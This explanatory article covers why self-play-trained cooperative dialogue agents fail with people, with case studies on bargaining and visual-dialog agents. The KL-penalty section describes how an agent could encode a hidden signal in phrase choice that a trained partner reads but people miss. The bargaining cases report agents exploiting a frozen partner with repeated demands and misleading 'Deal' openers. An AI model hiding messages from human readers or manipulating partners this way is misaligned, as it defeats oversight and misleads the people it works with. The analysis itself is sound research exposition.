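# Why Dialogue Agents Trained to Cooperate Can Fail with Human Partners

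## How agents learn to communicate, and why the partner matters

A dialogue agent is a computer program that exchanges messages with a partner, either a person or another program, to complete a task such as booking a flight, dividing goods or picking out one picture among several. Developers usually first train the agent to imitate text that people wrote. Imitation alone teaches the agent to write like those people, whether or not they got what they wanted, so many developers add reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led up to a high reward.

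Learning this way takes thousands or millions of attempts, and few developers can pay people to take part in them all, so the training partner is often another program. In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself or with a partner that learns alongside it. Self-play is easy to set up for cooperative games, in which all players receive the same reward and so gain only when they succeed together. Two agents that practise together can become very good at such a game and still fail with a person, because they have learned ways of speaking and listening that work only with each other.

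### How a message acquires meaning

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in 1969. In his signalling game, a speaker sees which of several states the world is in and sends one of several signals, which initially have no meaning. A listener sees only the signal and picks an act. Each state has exactly one right act, so picking an act amounts to guessing the state. Both players receive a point if the guess is right and nothing otherwise.

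Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analyse players who learn by very crude reinforcement, which they describe using urns. Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two signals, A and B. The speaker has one urn for each state, each holding one ball marked A and one marked B. The listener has one urn for each signal, each holding one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. Suppose the state is 1. The speaker draws A from the urn for state 1 and sends it, and the listener draws 1 from the urn for A. They succeed by luck, and each player then puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. The next time state 1 comes up, the speaker sends A with probability 2/3, and the listener interprets A as state 1 with probability 2/3. Including the rounds in which the speaker sends B and the listener still guesses right, the chance of success in state 1 has risen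 from 1/2 to 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is 11/18 or about 61%.

That lucky round also affects state 2. A listener who tends to read A as state 1 will be wrong more often when the speaker sends A in state 2, so B earns more points there, and the speaker's urn for state 2 slowly fills with Bs. In the end A means state 1 and B means state 2, but only in the sense that the speaker sends each signal in its state and the listener acts on it correctly. If the first lucky round had involved B, the meanings would more likely have been reversed, with the same reward.

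Neural networks can learn to communicate about photographs. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) showed two networks the same pair of pictures and marked the target for the speaker only. The speaker then sent the listener a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. Both networks received a reward of 1 if the listener pointed to the target and 0 if it did not. This reward was the only guidance on what the symbols should stand for. After 50,000 training games, the listener pointed to the target in 99% to 100% of test games.

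### Why separately trained pairs disagree

A pair's protocol is its whole mapping between situations, messages and responses. A protocol is a convention when it works because both partners follow it and another protocol would have worked as well. Driving on the right is a convention, and so is using message A for state 1. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) still uses Lewis's concept of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem with more than one possible solution.

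With n states and n signals, a protocol is perfect if it gives each state its own signal. The first state can have any of the n signals, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on down to one. This makes n! (n factorial) perfect protocols, a number that grows quickly with n. Two agents that learn any one of these protocols together score 100% with each other.

For n = 2, there are two protocols. One uses A for state 1 and B for state 2, and the other swaps them. Suppose we match the speaker from one trained pair with the listener from another, and each pair was equally likely to have learned either protocol. Half the time they share a protocol and get both states right, and the rest of the time they get both wrong. Their average accuracy is 50%, the same as if the listener ignored the signal and guessed.

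For n = 3 there are six. Let the speaker use A, B and C for states 1, 2 and 3. The listener may have learned any of these readings:

| Listener reads A, B, C as | States understood correctly |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 of 3 |

The right-hand column adds up to six correct states over six listeners, so a listener understands one state in three on average. For any number of states n, the average agreement is 1/n, because a listener with a randomly chosen protocol is equally likely to connect any signal with each of the n states, and only one of them is right. With ten states there are 3,628,800 perfect protocols, and strangers agree on one state in ten on average.

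*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler example. Two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. Strangers match one time in ten. If one lever pays only 0.9, two careful strangers could both choose it because it is the only one that differs from the others. Agents trained by ordinary self-play avoid that lever because a pair that trains together can always agree on one worth 1.0, but a stranger could not predict which one.

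The 1/n figure assumes that trained pairs always reach a perfect protocol and that all protocols are equally likely, but neither always holds. Earlier work had shown that the urn players always reach a perfect protocol when there are two states and two signals, but Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved that with more states they can settle on a flawed one. In a game with three states, a pair might use two signals for state 1 and a single signal for both 2 and 3. The listener then has to guess between 2 and 3, and the pair's score stays at two thirds. The assumption that all protocols are equally likely fits arbitrary symbols but not English very well, since anyone who learned English from other people has already ruled out nearly all the alternatives.

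Researchers test for arbitrary conventions with cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn by self-play to swerve either left or right, and crash half the time when they meet robots from another training run. Agents in real training runs can do much worse than such small games might suggest. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, where the top score is 25, agents that Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with their trained partners and 2.52 in cross-play. A low cross-play score suggests that agents will also play badly with people, but a high score doesn't guarantee that they will play well, because agents from the same training method may share habits that people lack. Fukushima and Puphal also point out that a drop in score after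 a change of partner shows that a convention existed, but not what it was.

### Competition and cooperation

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker, even though they trained without human opponents. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains this success by arguing that competition protects an agent from distribution shift in a way that cooperation does not. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. In dialogue, the main difference is usually how the partner behaves.

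A game with two moves is enough to see it. The AI goes left or right, and then the human does. The numbers in the example of Carroll and colleagues fit this set of endings:

| | Human then goes left | Human then goes right |
|---|---|---|
| AI goes left | 1 | 8 |
| AI goes right | 3 | 7 |

Suppose first that the game is zero-sum, so whatever the AI wins, the human loses. A good opponent will limit the AI to 1 on the left and 3 on the right, so the AI goes right and expects 3. If the human makes a mistake and also goes right, the AI gets 7. An optimal player in a two-player zero-sum game has already planned for the opponent's best reply, and any other reply leaves the player at least as well off. Real programs only approximate optimal play, so their guarantee is also approximate, but it largely explains how an agent can train without people and still beat them.

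If both players instead receive the number in the table, the AI expects a partner who wants the same thing it does, so it goes left to get 8. But if the human also goes left, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game. Going right would have earned 7 if the human moved as expected and 3 otherwise. If the human makes the unexpected move with probability p whichever way the AI goes, going left earns 8 − 7p on average and going right earns 7 − 4p, so going right is better once p exceeds one third. An agent that has only played with its trained partner has learned to treat p as close to zero.

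Carroll and colleagues describe the human's move as a mistake, but the pair would lose just as much if nobody had made a mistake. A driver who swerves left because everyone at home does so is not driving badly. The signalling game and the payoff tree give two reasons for failure. People fall short of the best play that the agent's strategy depends on, and they also follow other conventions that are just as good, so a more skilful human partner would remove only the first problem. The argument leaves open how large the loss will be in practice, since people can notice an odd partner and adjust. In Carroll and colleagues' tests with the video game Overcooked, the loss was smaller with real people than with a computer model of them.

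### Starting from human language

Most current dialogue agents are built on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of human text to predict what comes next. Such an agent already shares a convention with its future users, which is their language. Training the agent for reward with reinforcement learning can then move its language away from human usage, a change called language drift. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure drift in principle as the divergence between what the model writes and what people would write. Drift may garble the grammar, or it may leave every sentence fluent and true while the trained partner infers things from it that a person would not.

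The partner in training is now often a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of the conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making one. A role-played simulator is an ordinary assistant model instructed to act as a user, while a fine-tuned simulator is a model trained further on messages from real users. The choice matters because the user's reaction determines what the agent sees next. Role-played users tend to be cooperative, well organised and predictable, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. An agent trained only with role-played users gets little practice at recovering from confusion, so it faces a distribution shift when it talks to real users, even if both sides write perfect English.

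Developers have a standard tool against language drift, the KL penalty. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the agent for moving away from it. In place of reward alone, the agent maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here x is the conversation so far, y the agent's reply, r the reward, π the agent's probabilities over replies and π_ref those of the reference model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applies it reply by reply, subtracting β log(π/π_ref) from the reward. This lowers the reward for any reply that the agent is more likely to give than the reference model is, and the reduction grows with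 the ratio.

Raising β keeps the agent closer to the reference model, but the agent gives up reward to stay there. According to *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), the best policy under this objective weights each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. Suppose the reference model uses an odd phrase 10% of the time and an ordinary one 90% of the time, and the odd phrase earns one point more from the trained partner. The best policy then uses the odd phrase 11% of the time with β = 10, 23% with β = 1, and 86% with β = 0.25. With β = 0, it uses only the odd phrase. Ziegler and colleagues found in practice that the further they let their model move from the reference, the more reward it earned and the less natural its text became. Even so, several recent training recipes set β to zero because their developers got better performance that way.

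The penalty is also limited because it compares the agent's wording with the reference model's without measuring how anyone interprets the words. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write "the dog on the left" and "the left-hand dog". An agent could use that choice to signal something unrelated, which a trained partner could learn to read but a person would miss. Always picking one phrase in a given situation doubles its probability, which adds a penalty of β × log 2, or about 0.07 points when β is 0.1. If success is worth one point, the signal increases the agent's total reward when it raises the trained partner's success rate by more than seven percentage points.

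### Two kinds of harm

An agent may fail at its task, or people may become unable to understand what it means, and either problem can occur without the other. A robot that swerves left can crash even though anyone can see what it is doing. The picture-naming networks succeeded at their game, but with symbols that people could not readily understand. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a later experiment in which networks trained on that game did nearly as well when blobs of random noise replaced the photographs. The networks were probably comparing shallow visual features of the two images rather than using symbols to mean anything like "dog". In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), agents that see different environments learn to coordinate even though they interpret their signals differently from each other. A good score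 with the partner an agent trained with is therefore weak evidence that a person could follow the conversation, and researchers have to test for that separately.

The nine cases below date from 2017 to 2026 and range from laboratory games to assistants in everyday use. Each allows a comparison, either between the partner an agent trained with and someone else, or between agents whose training drew on people in different ways or to different degrees. A few are not strictly cooperative games, since bargainers and Diplomacy players have partly opposed interests and a reasoning model that writes out its working has no partner. Even then, training or planning for a good outcome can make language differ from what people expect. The cases were chosen for these comparisons, so they are good evidence of how these failures arise and what reduces them, but not of how common they are.

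## Deal or No Deal: bargaining agents in 2017 and 2024

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI research laboratory, trained agents to bargain in English and tested them with people. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley ran the same game with a much stronger language model and changed the rewards to make the game fully cooperative or fully competitive.

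The original game is only partly cooperative, but neither player scores anything unless they reach a deal and both understand it the same way.

### The game

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both get 10. They type messages to each other until one marks the deal as done, and then each privately enters the division they think they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

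In one game between an agent and a person, the pool held one book, one hat and three balls:

| | Book | Hat | Each ball | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Value to the person | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The agent offered the balls in return for the book and the hat. The person refused and asked for the book. The agent kept asking for the book and the hat until the person settled for the three balls. The agent scored 6 + 4 = 10 and the person 3 × 2 = 6. If the person had thought the hat was theirs too and entered it, both would have scored zero.

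This deal is Pareto optimal, which means that neither player could score more without the other scoring less. Suppose the agent had instead taken the book and one ball, leaving the hat and two balls for the person. The agent would have scored 6 and the person 5. This second deal is not Pareto optimal, because the ball is worth nothing to the agent and giving it to the person would have raised the person's score to 7. A Pareto optimal deal can still be unfair, since giving the person the whole pool would also qualify.

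### Imitation, then practice for points

Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 dialogues between pairs of paid workers. They then trained a neural network to predict the next word and the final division from one player's values and the conversation so far. The agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

In the second stage, the agent practised with another program and learned by reinforcement. After each conversation, the training procedure compared the agent's score with its running average. It then made every word the agent had written more likely in similar situations if the score was above average, and less likely if it was below. The procedure did not reward good English, and when the researchers updated both players this way, their language moved away from human usage. Two learners can change their language together, much as the urn players settle on a signal.

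The researchers limited the drift in two ways. They froze the partner, a copy of the imitation agent, so that it kept reading and writing as it had learned to from people. An odd phrase could earn points only if this partner already responded well to it. They also trained the agent on human dialogues again after every four reinforcement updates. With both measures, the agent's perplexity on human test dialogues rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so a lower figure means the model predicts human text better.

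Freezing the partner stops the pair from inventing a code together, but the agent can still learn to exploit the partner's fixed weaknesses. In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi trained an agent on the same game using a similar method. In one dialogue, the agent answers every counter-offer with "I need the hat and ball", and the partner gives in after the third time. Across 200 test scenarios, this agent used five different replies, down from 109 before reinforcement learning, while its average score rose from 3.75 to 7.61.

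### Results with people

Lewis and colleagues also let some of their agents plan. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten messages, simulates five ways the conversation could continue after each one, and sends the message with the best average result. They tested four versions with the frozen imitation partner and with people, who had been told they were talking to other people. The scores count failed negotiations as zero.

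| Agent | Agent's score with imitation partner | Deals with imitation partner | Agent's score with people | People's own score | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning and planning together raised the agent's average score with the imitation partner from 5.4 to 8.3, but its score with people went from 4.7 to 4.6. The agent won better terms when it reached a deal, averaging 8.0 points against 6.2 for imitation alone, but fewer deals cancelled out this advantage. Facebook announced that its best agent matched human negotiators. The scores were roughly even, at 4.6 for the agent and 4.2 for its human partners, but both were well below the 6.0 points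 people averaged when they played each other and agreed 80.1% of the time.

The failed deals came largely from hard bargaining. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation partner than on people, who often preferred to leave with nothing. The pay terms may also have contributed. The workers who supplied the original dialogues received a flat fee and a small bonus for a perfect score. If the people in the tests were paid the same way, they lost no money by refusing a bad deal.

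The agent with both additions also often opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, these words usually came at the end, and the other player rarely went on bargaining afterwards. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent used the words because its model of a partner tended to accept any offer that came with them. The messages were in good English, but people found the tactic frustrating.

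One way to protect an agent's language is to use reinforcement learning only to train its choice of moves. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues split the agent into parts. One part chooses a move, such as proposing a price of $50, and another picks a suitable sentence from those people wrote in earlier negotiations. When online workers chatted with the systems, those built this way completed the task more often and bargained more like people than earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues let their agent learn its own set of moves from the data, and it kept more varied language while scoring nearly as well with the simulated partner. With either design, an agent can still learn a strategy that suits only the program it practises with.

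### Did Facebook shut down an AI for inventing a language?

Facebook announced the research on 14 June 2017 and mentioned in the same post that two agents learning together had drifted away from English. The story spread during July, and by the end of the month the press was reporting that alarmed researchers had shut down their chatbots for inventing a secret language.

The bots did drift from English. *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (Nextgov, 2017) includes a transcript in which one bot keeps writing variants of "balls have zero to me to me to me", while the other answers with strings of "i" and "everything else". A Facebook spokesperson told Nextgov that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said that the agents had not been rewarded for sticking to English and could come to use repetition as a code. For example,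 saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. His example illustrates how such a code could work, but an occasional deal is weak evidence that the repetitions in the transcript meant anything.

Mike Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The group wanted bots that could talk to people, so when some early experiments produced bots that used English words in ways people wouldn't, the researchers stopped those runs and added rewards for normal English. Lewis said that if this counted as shutting down AI, every researcher shut down AI whenever they stopped a job on a machine. Sneha reported in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (2017) that Batra also denied the shutdown in his own post.

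### The same game with GPT-3.5

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), Liao, Tomlin and Klein replaced the small networks of 2017 with GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI. They also changed what the players were trying to achieve. If X is the value of a player's own items and Y the value of the other player's, the player receives

$$R = X + \lambda Y.$$

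With λ = 0, this is the original game, which they call semi-competitive. With λ = 1, both players receive the same total, so the game is cooperative. With λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is strictly competitive. The deal above, worth 10 to one player and 6 to the other in the original game, would give them 16 each in the cooperative game and 4 and −4 in the strictly competitive one.

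Training repeated a simple cycle up to ten times:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games with each other.
2. The researchers compute the average reward, counting failed games as zero.
3. They keep the dialogues whose reward was above average, from each player's point of view.
4. They train the model to imitate those dialogues, and the next cycle starts with the updated model.

This procedure includes no human dialogues and no KL penalty, and both players change after every round. A similar set-up ruined the bots' English in 2017, but this time the language stayed readable. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, or that stronger language models are less prone to the problem. The filter may also have helped, because the model imitates only text it has already written, so an odd usage has to appear by chance and then turn up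 in enough successful games before it can spread.

To test the model with people, the researchers invited 60 online workers and paid them for each point they earned. They collected 1,175 games with the model from every second round of training. In the table, the scores after training are the best that Liao and colleagues report. The other rates are from after the tenth round and cover all games, including failed ones.

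| | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Cooperative: deals | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
| Cooperative: Pareto optimal | 5.8% | 89.6% | 16.3% | 38.0% |
| Semi-competitive: score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Semi-competitive: deals | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Semi-competitive: Pareto optimal | 2.2% | 46.0% | 8.9% | 49.0% |

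So self-play training also helped a great deal when the model played with people, even in the cooperative game, where we would expect trouble based on the argument about competition and cooperation. But the improvement was smaller than the self-play results suggested. Among cooperative games that ended in a deal, about 98% were Pareto optimal when the model played itself, compared with only 59% when it played a person.

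### Most of the gain was learning to finish a game

Before training, GPT-3.5 could barely play the game. In the cooperative version, it broke the rules in 56% of self-play games, such as by sending a message and a proposal at once, and 22% of games ended early because it made five such errors in a row. It also invented items, misstated its own values and entered proposals that contradicted what it had just agreed to. Only 6.8% of games ended in a deal, which would be about 34 of the first 500. The average score was so low that nearly any deal scored above it, so the first round of filtering mostly taught the model to complete a game.

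After training, errors occurred in fewer than 1% of games. The share of messages that GPT-4 judged false or inconsistent fell from 24% to 4% in the cooperative version and from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive one. Bargaining skill changed much less. In semi-competitive games with people, the correlation between training round and score was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when the researchers left out games without a deal, so the model was reaching more deals with people but not better ones.

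The cooperative figures fit the same explanation. The untrained model averaged 4.6 points with people and reached a deal 32.7% of the time, so each deal was worth about 14 points. That is close to the best possible average of 15, which left little to gain once a person and the model agreed.

Liao and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human games from the 2017 collection. It scored 4.8 with people in the semi-competitive game, close to the 4.9 from self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play then raised its score to 5.7. Self-play added something to what the model learned from human examples, but most of the benefit came from learning how the game worked.

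### People can carry a weak agent

In the cooperative game, the untrained model scored 0.7 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with people. People guided it past its usual mistakes, for example by telling it which items to propose. In the semi-competitive game, they had less reason to help, and the model scored only 0.8 with them.

Lin, Tomlin and colleagues had seen the same pattern in *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023). They gave pairs of players three tasks: assigning reviewers to papers, planning a day out in a city, and finding flights for a group of friends. Each player had only part of the information, and both received the same reward, based on the quality of the final decision. Pairs of people did best, scoring roughly 90% of the maximum on the first two tasks and close to 100% on the third. People paired with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, did worse, and two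 copies of GPT-3 did worst, although they used more words. Lin and colleagues suggest that people made up for some of the model's failures by volunteering information and keeping the conversation on track.

An agent's score with people can therefore overstate its ability, because the person may be putting in most of the effort, which the reward doesn't measure. The 13 participants in this study found the task frustrating. GPT-3 ignored plain requests, made up flights, and got stuck on similar proposals, to the point that the researchers told participants to accept the best one they could get.

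These results also complicate the comparison between self-play and human play, because a person is usually a more capable partner than a copy of the model but doesn't share its habits. An untrained model scores higher with people than with its copy because the difference in skill matters more than the difference in habits. After training, the copies are competent and have adapted to each other, so the model scores lower with people. An agent that scores about as well with people as in self-play may therefore still lose a good deal from poor fit, with human skill making up part of the loss.

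### Why scores with people began to fall

In the cooperative game, the score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. The fall was probably large, because the final model reached deals in 64.0% of games. With a best possible average of 15 points, that rate could yield only about 9.6, so the model that scored 11.6 must have reached deals more often.

The most likely cause is the length of the messages. Cooperative self-play dialogues grew much longer during training, and the models often listed their exact values for every item. This is a good way to find the best division when the partner is another copy of the model, because the copy processes every word and the time it takes doesn't matter. People sometimes didn't finish reading the long messages and then entered the wrong items. Liao and colleagues consider this partly human error, but also a failure to communicate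 efficiently. They did not test whether shorter messages would have prevented the decline.

Other runs declined in a similar way. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on semi-competitive games that GPT-4 had played with itself, then continued with self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the copy's score with people dropped from 5.8 to 3.6, while its self-play score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, so the self-play score alone would not have revealed the problem. The copy that started from 300 human games fell only from 5.7 to 5.5 with people over the same two rounds. Human examples might keep an agent's behavior closer to that of its future partners for longer, though one run of each kind is weak evidence.

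### The competitive version transferred worst

The strictly competitive version transferred worst, which suggests that competition doesn't protect an agent from unfamiliar partners. The model learned to reach deals with a copy of itself, but it didn't improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests about 95% of its games with people ended without a deal.

The cause was that the model learned to enter the items the other player should receive, when players are supposed to enter the items they will receive themselves. For example, two copies of the model might divide the pool of one book, one hat and three balls by agreeing that the first gets the book and the hat. The first copy then enters the three balls, and the second enters the book and the hat. The entries add up to the whole pool, so the game accepts them. But a person in place of the second copy would correctly enter the three balls,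 which the agent has also entered, and the deal would fail.

The filter let this habit spread. In a strictly competitive game, at most one player can score above zero, so few dialogues passed the usual test. Liao and colleagues therefore also kept games that ended in a valid deal with a score of zero. With so few successes to learn from, any trick that produced matching entries could become dominant.

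This result is compatible with the argument of Carroll and colleagues, which concerns an optimal player's score. In the strictly competitive game, a player can always secure at least zero by claiming the whole pool. Either the entries clash and both players get nothing, or the other player has claimed nothing and loses by 10. Any deal that gives one player a positive score gives the other a negative one, so a player who is about to lose does better by refusing. An agent that never makes a deal is therefore as safe as the theory predicts. It looks like a failure because Liao and colleagues measured how often the players agreed, and agreement takes coordination whatever the rewards are. Their training method also wasn't a search for optimal play, since the agent learned to imitate successful games without any test of how a better opponent would have replied.

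The experiment shows that the label "competitive" is a poor guide to whether an agent will work with strangers. Chess players need to share only the rules, which are enforced during play. Bargainers also need to share a language and a way of recording what they agreed, and self-play can change both. The label also leaves out two advantages of the cooperative version. Its players gained from every deal, so there were more successes to filter, and people had a reason to help.

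### Later self-play with language models

More recent work has mostly measured self-play agents against other models. In *IB-RL* (2026), Wang, Cai and colleagues returned to the original semi-competitive game with Qwen models. An agent trained against one frozen partner reached deals in 89.7% of games with that partner, but in only 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had not trained with. The researchers also trained two separate models together, giving each its own reward and a KL penalty, and sometimes pairing it with earlier versions of the other. These models reached deals in 97.4% of games with each other, and in 92.7% to 98.4% with two models they had not trained with.

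Updating both agents, which had ruined the language in 2017, gave better results with unfamiliar models than updating only one. But when Wang and colleagues had the trained agent negotiate with a copy of itself, the deal rate fell to about 71%. The unfamiliar models were also capable language models that may have adjusted to the agent, and they would not lose patience with a long message as a person might.

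*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) tests its method on adversarial language games, including a negotiation, and compares it with several earlier self-play systems for zero-sum games. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) trains persuasive and supportive agents with simulated users and uses human raters to check the simulation. Across 100 dialogues, their ratings of how rationally the simulated user behaved correlated at 0.81 with those of the AI judge used in training. This is good evidence that the judge recognises irrational behaviour in a simulated user, but a real user might behave quite differently with the same agent.

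## GuessWhich: better with a machine partner, no better with people

Bargainers have partly opposed interests, so people sometimes had good reason to turn down an agent's offer. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Das, Kottur and colleagues trained two agents on a game without that conflict, in which one describes a picture and the other works out which picture it is. The training improved the pair's score, but researchers found no improvement when people took the place of one agent.

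### The game and the training

The answerer sees a photograph. The questioner sees only a one-sentence caption, for example about two zebras walking around their pen. The questioner asks ten questions in English, and after each answer it guesses what the photograph looks like. The guess is a list of numbers of the kind an image-recognition network computes from a picture, so similar pictures have similar lists. If y is the true list and ŷ_t the guess after round t, both agents receive

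$$r_t=\lVert y-\hat y_{t-1}\rVert^2-\lVert y-\hat y_t\rVert^2.$$

If an exchange reduces the squared distance from 50 to 42, each agent gets 8 points. If a misleading answer then raises it to 47, each loses 5.

The agents first learned by imitating conversations in which online workers discussed 68,000 photographs. At this stage, their mistakes did not carry over into later rounds, because training replaced each of their messages with the human one before the next round. Das and colleagues then had the agents talk to each other and updated both by reinforcement learning. To keep the agents' English intact, they first used reinforcement only for the tenth round and imitation for the rest, then extended reinforcement to one earlier round at a time until it covered the whole conversation.

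Das and colleagues tested the pair on about 9,500 new photographs, ranking them by closeness to the questioner's final guess. Joint training moved the right photograph up by more than three percentile points, or roughly 300 places. The conversations also became slightly less repetitive. With one picture of skiers, the imitation-only questioner used five of its ten questions to ask whether they were wearing goggles, while the jointly trained one asked about trees three times and buildings three times. The jointly trained answerer said "I can't tell" less often and gave more detail. Das and colleagues also report that the questioner shifted towards questions its partner was good at answering.

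People could follow these conversations. When they read one and tried to pick the right photograph out of 16, the shot's average position in their guesses improved from 3.70 to 2.73 after the agents were trained jointly. But they were reading both sides of a finished conversation, whereas someone using the answerer would have to ask the questions.

### A person asks the questions

Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, replaced the questioner with a person. They kept the answerer because it seemed more useful, for example for telling a visually impaired user what is in a picture. In their version, GuessWhich, the player sees a caption and a pool of similar photographs, asks nine questions, and then clicks on photographs until they find the right one. The score is the number of guesses, so lower is better.

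Each player was an online worker who played ten games with one version of the answerer. The researchers collected complete sets from 28 players for the imitation-only version and 28 for the jointly trained one, 560 games in all. They paid $5 for the set and up to $3 more for good guesses. They also ran the game with machine questioners:

| Questioner | Guesses with imitation-only answerer | Guesses with jointly trained answerer |
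|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.86 | 7.19 |
| Machine, imitation only | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Machine, jointly trained | 4.7 | 4.7 |

People did slightly worse with the jointly trained answerer, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The 95% confidence intervals were 6.86 ± 0.53 and 7.19 ± 0.55. Players also rated the two versions about equally on accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

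The machine questioners needed fewer guesses than people, though this may be partly because of how the researchers chose the pictures. Each secret photograph had image features close to the average for some type of object. The machine guesses using very similar features, so even a vague guess at a typical zebra picture would tend to be close to the right one.

### Could the study have detected a modest gain?

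The study was probably too small to detect a modest benefit from joint training. The margin of error on the difference between the two versions is √(0.53² + 0.55²), or about 0.76 guesses. Joint training could therefore have reduced the number of guesses people needed by up to 0.4 or increased it by up to 1.1. If the true reduction had been half a guess, a study of this size would have found a significant difference only about one time in four. An 80% chance would have required a reduction of about 1.1 guesses. These estimates treat the games as independent, which is not quite true because each person played ten.

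The study rules out a large gain for people. Joint training of both machines cut the number of guesses they needed from 5.6 to 4.7, and the new answerer clearly did not help people by as much as 0.9 guesses.

But the machines gained little from the new answerer either. Replacing only the answerer saved 0.3 guesses with the imitation-only questioner and none with the trained one, while replacing only the questioner saved 0.9 or 0.6, depending on the answerer. Most of the improvement came from the questioner, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced with people. If people had benefited from the new answerer as much as the imitation-only questioner did, the study would have had about one chance in eight of detecting it. The result is therefore weak evidence that the answerer's skill failed to carry over to people, but much better evidence that we can't judge from a pair's score how useful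 either agent will be on its own. A test in which people answered the trained questioner might have shown a gain, and the researchers suggested it as future work.

### Other possible causes

The answerer may also have adapted to the questions its partner tended to ask. People mostly asked yes-or-no questions. Questions about colours and numbers were the next most common, and some people just typed a word such as "people". During reinforcement training the answerer saw only a program's questions, so it got no direct practice with questions like these. In a separate test, Das and colleagues gave the answerer questions written by people and had it rank 100 possible answers to each. Joint training improved the average rank of the answer a person had given only from 21.83 to 21.54. They point out that a correct answer can be worded differently from the human one, so this measure could miss some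 improvement.

Two years later, some of the same researchers tried to give the answerer more varied practice. *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions* (Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) added a training term that pushed the questioner to change its internal record of the conversation after every round, which required each exchange to differ from the last. The number of different questions per ten-question conversation rose from 6.70 to 8.19. The pair identified pictures better, and people rated the conversations as more consistent, fluent and detailed. But the answerer was not significantly better at answering questions written by people than the one from the original joint training. This suggests that repetition was not the main problem, although the varied questions still came from a program, and practice with people's questions might have helped more.

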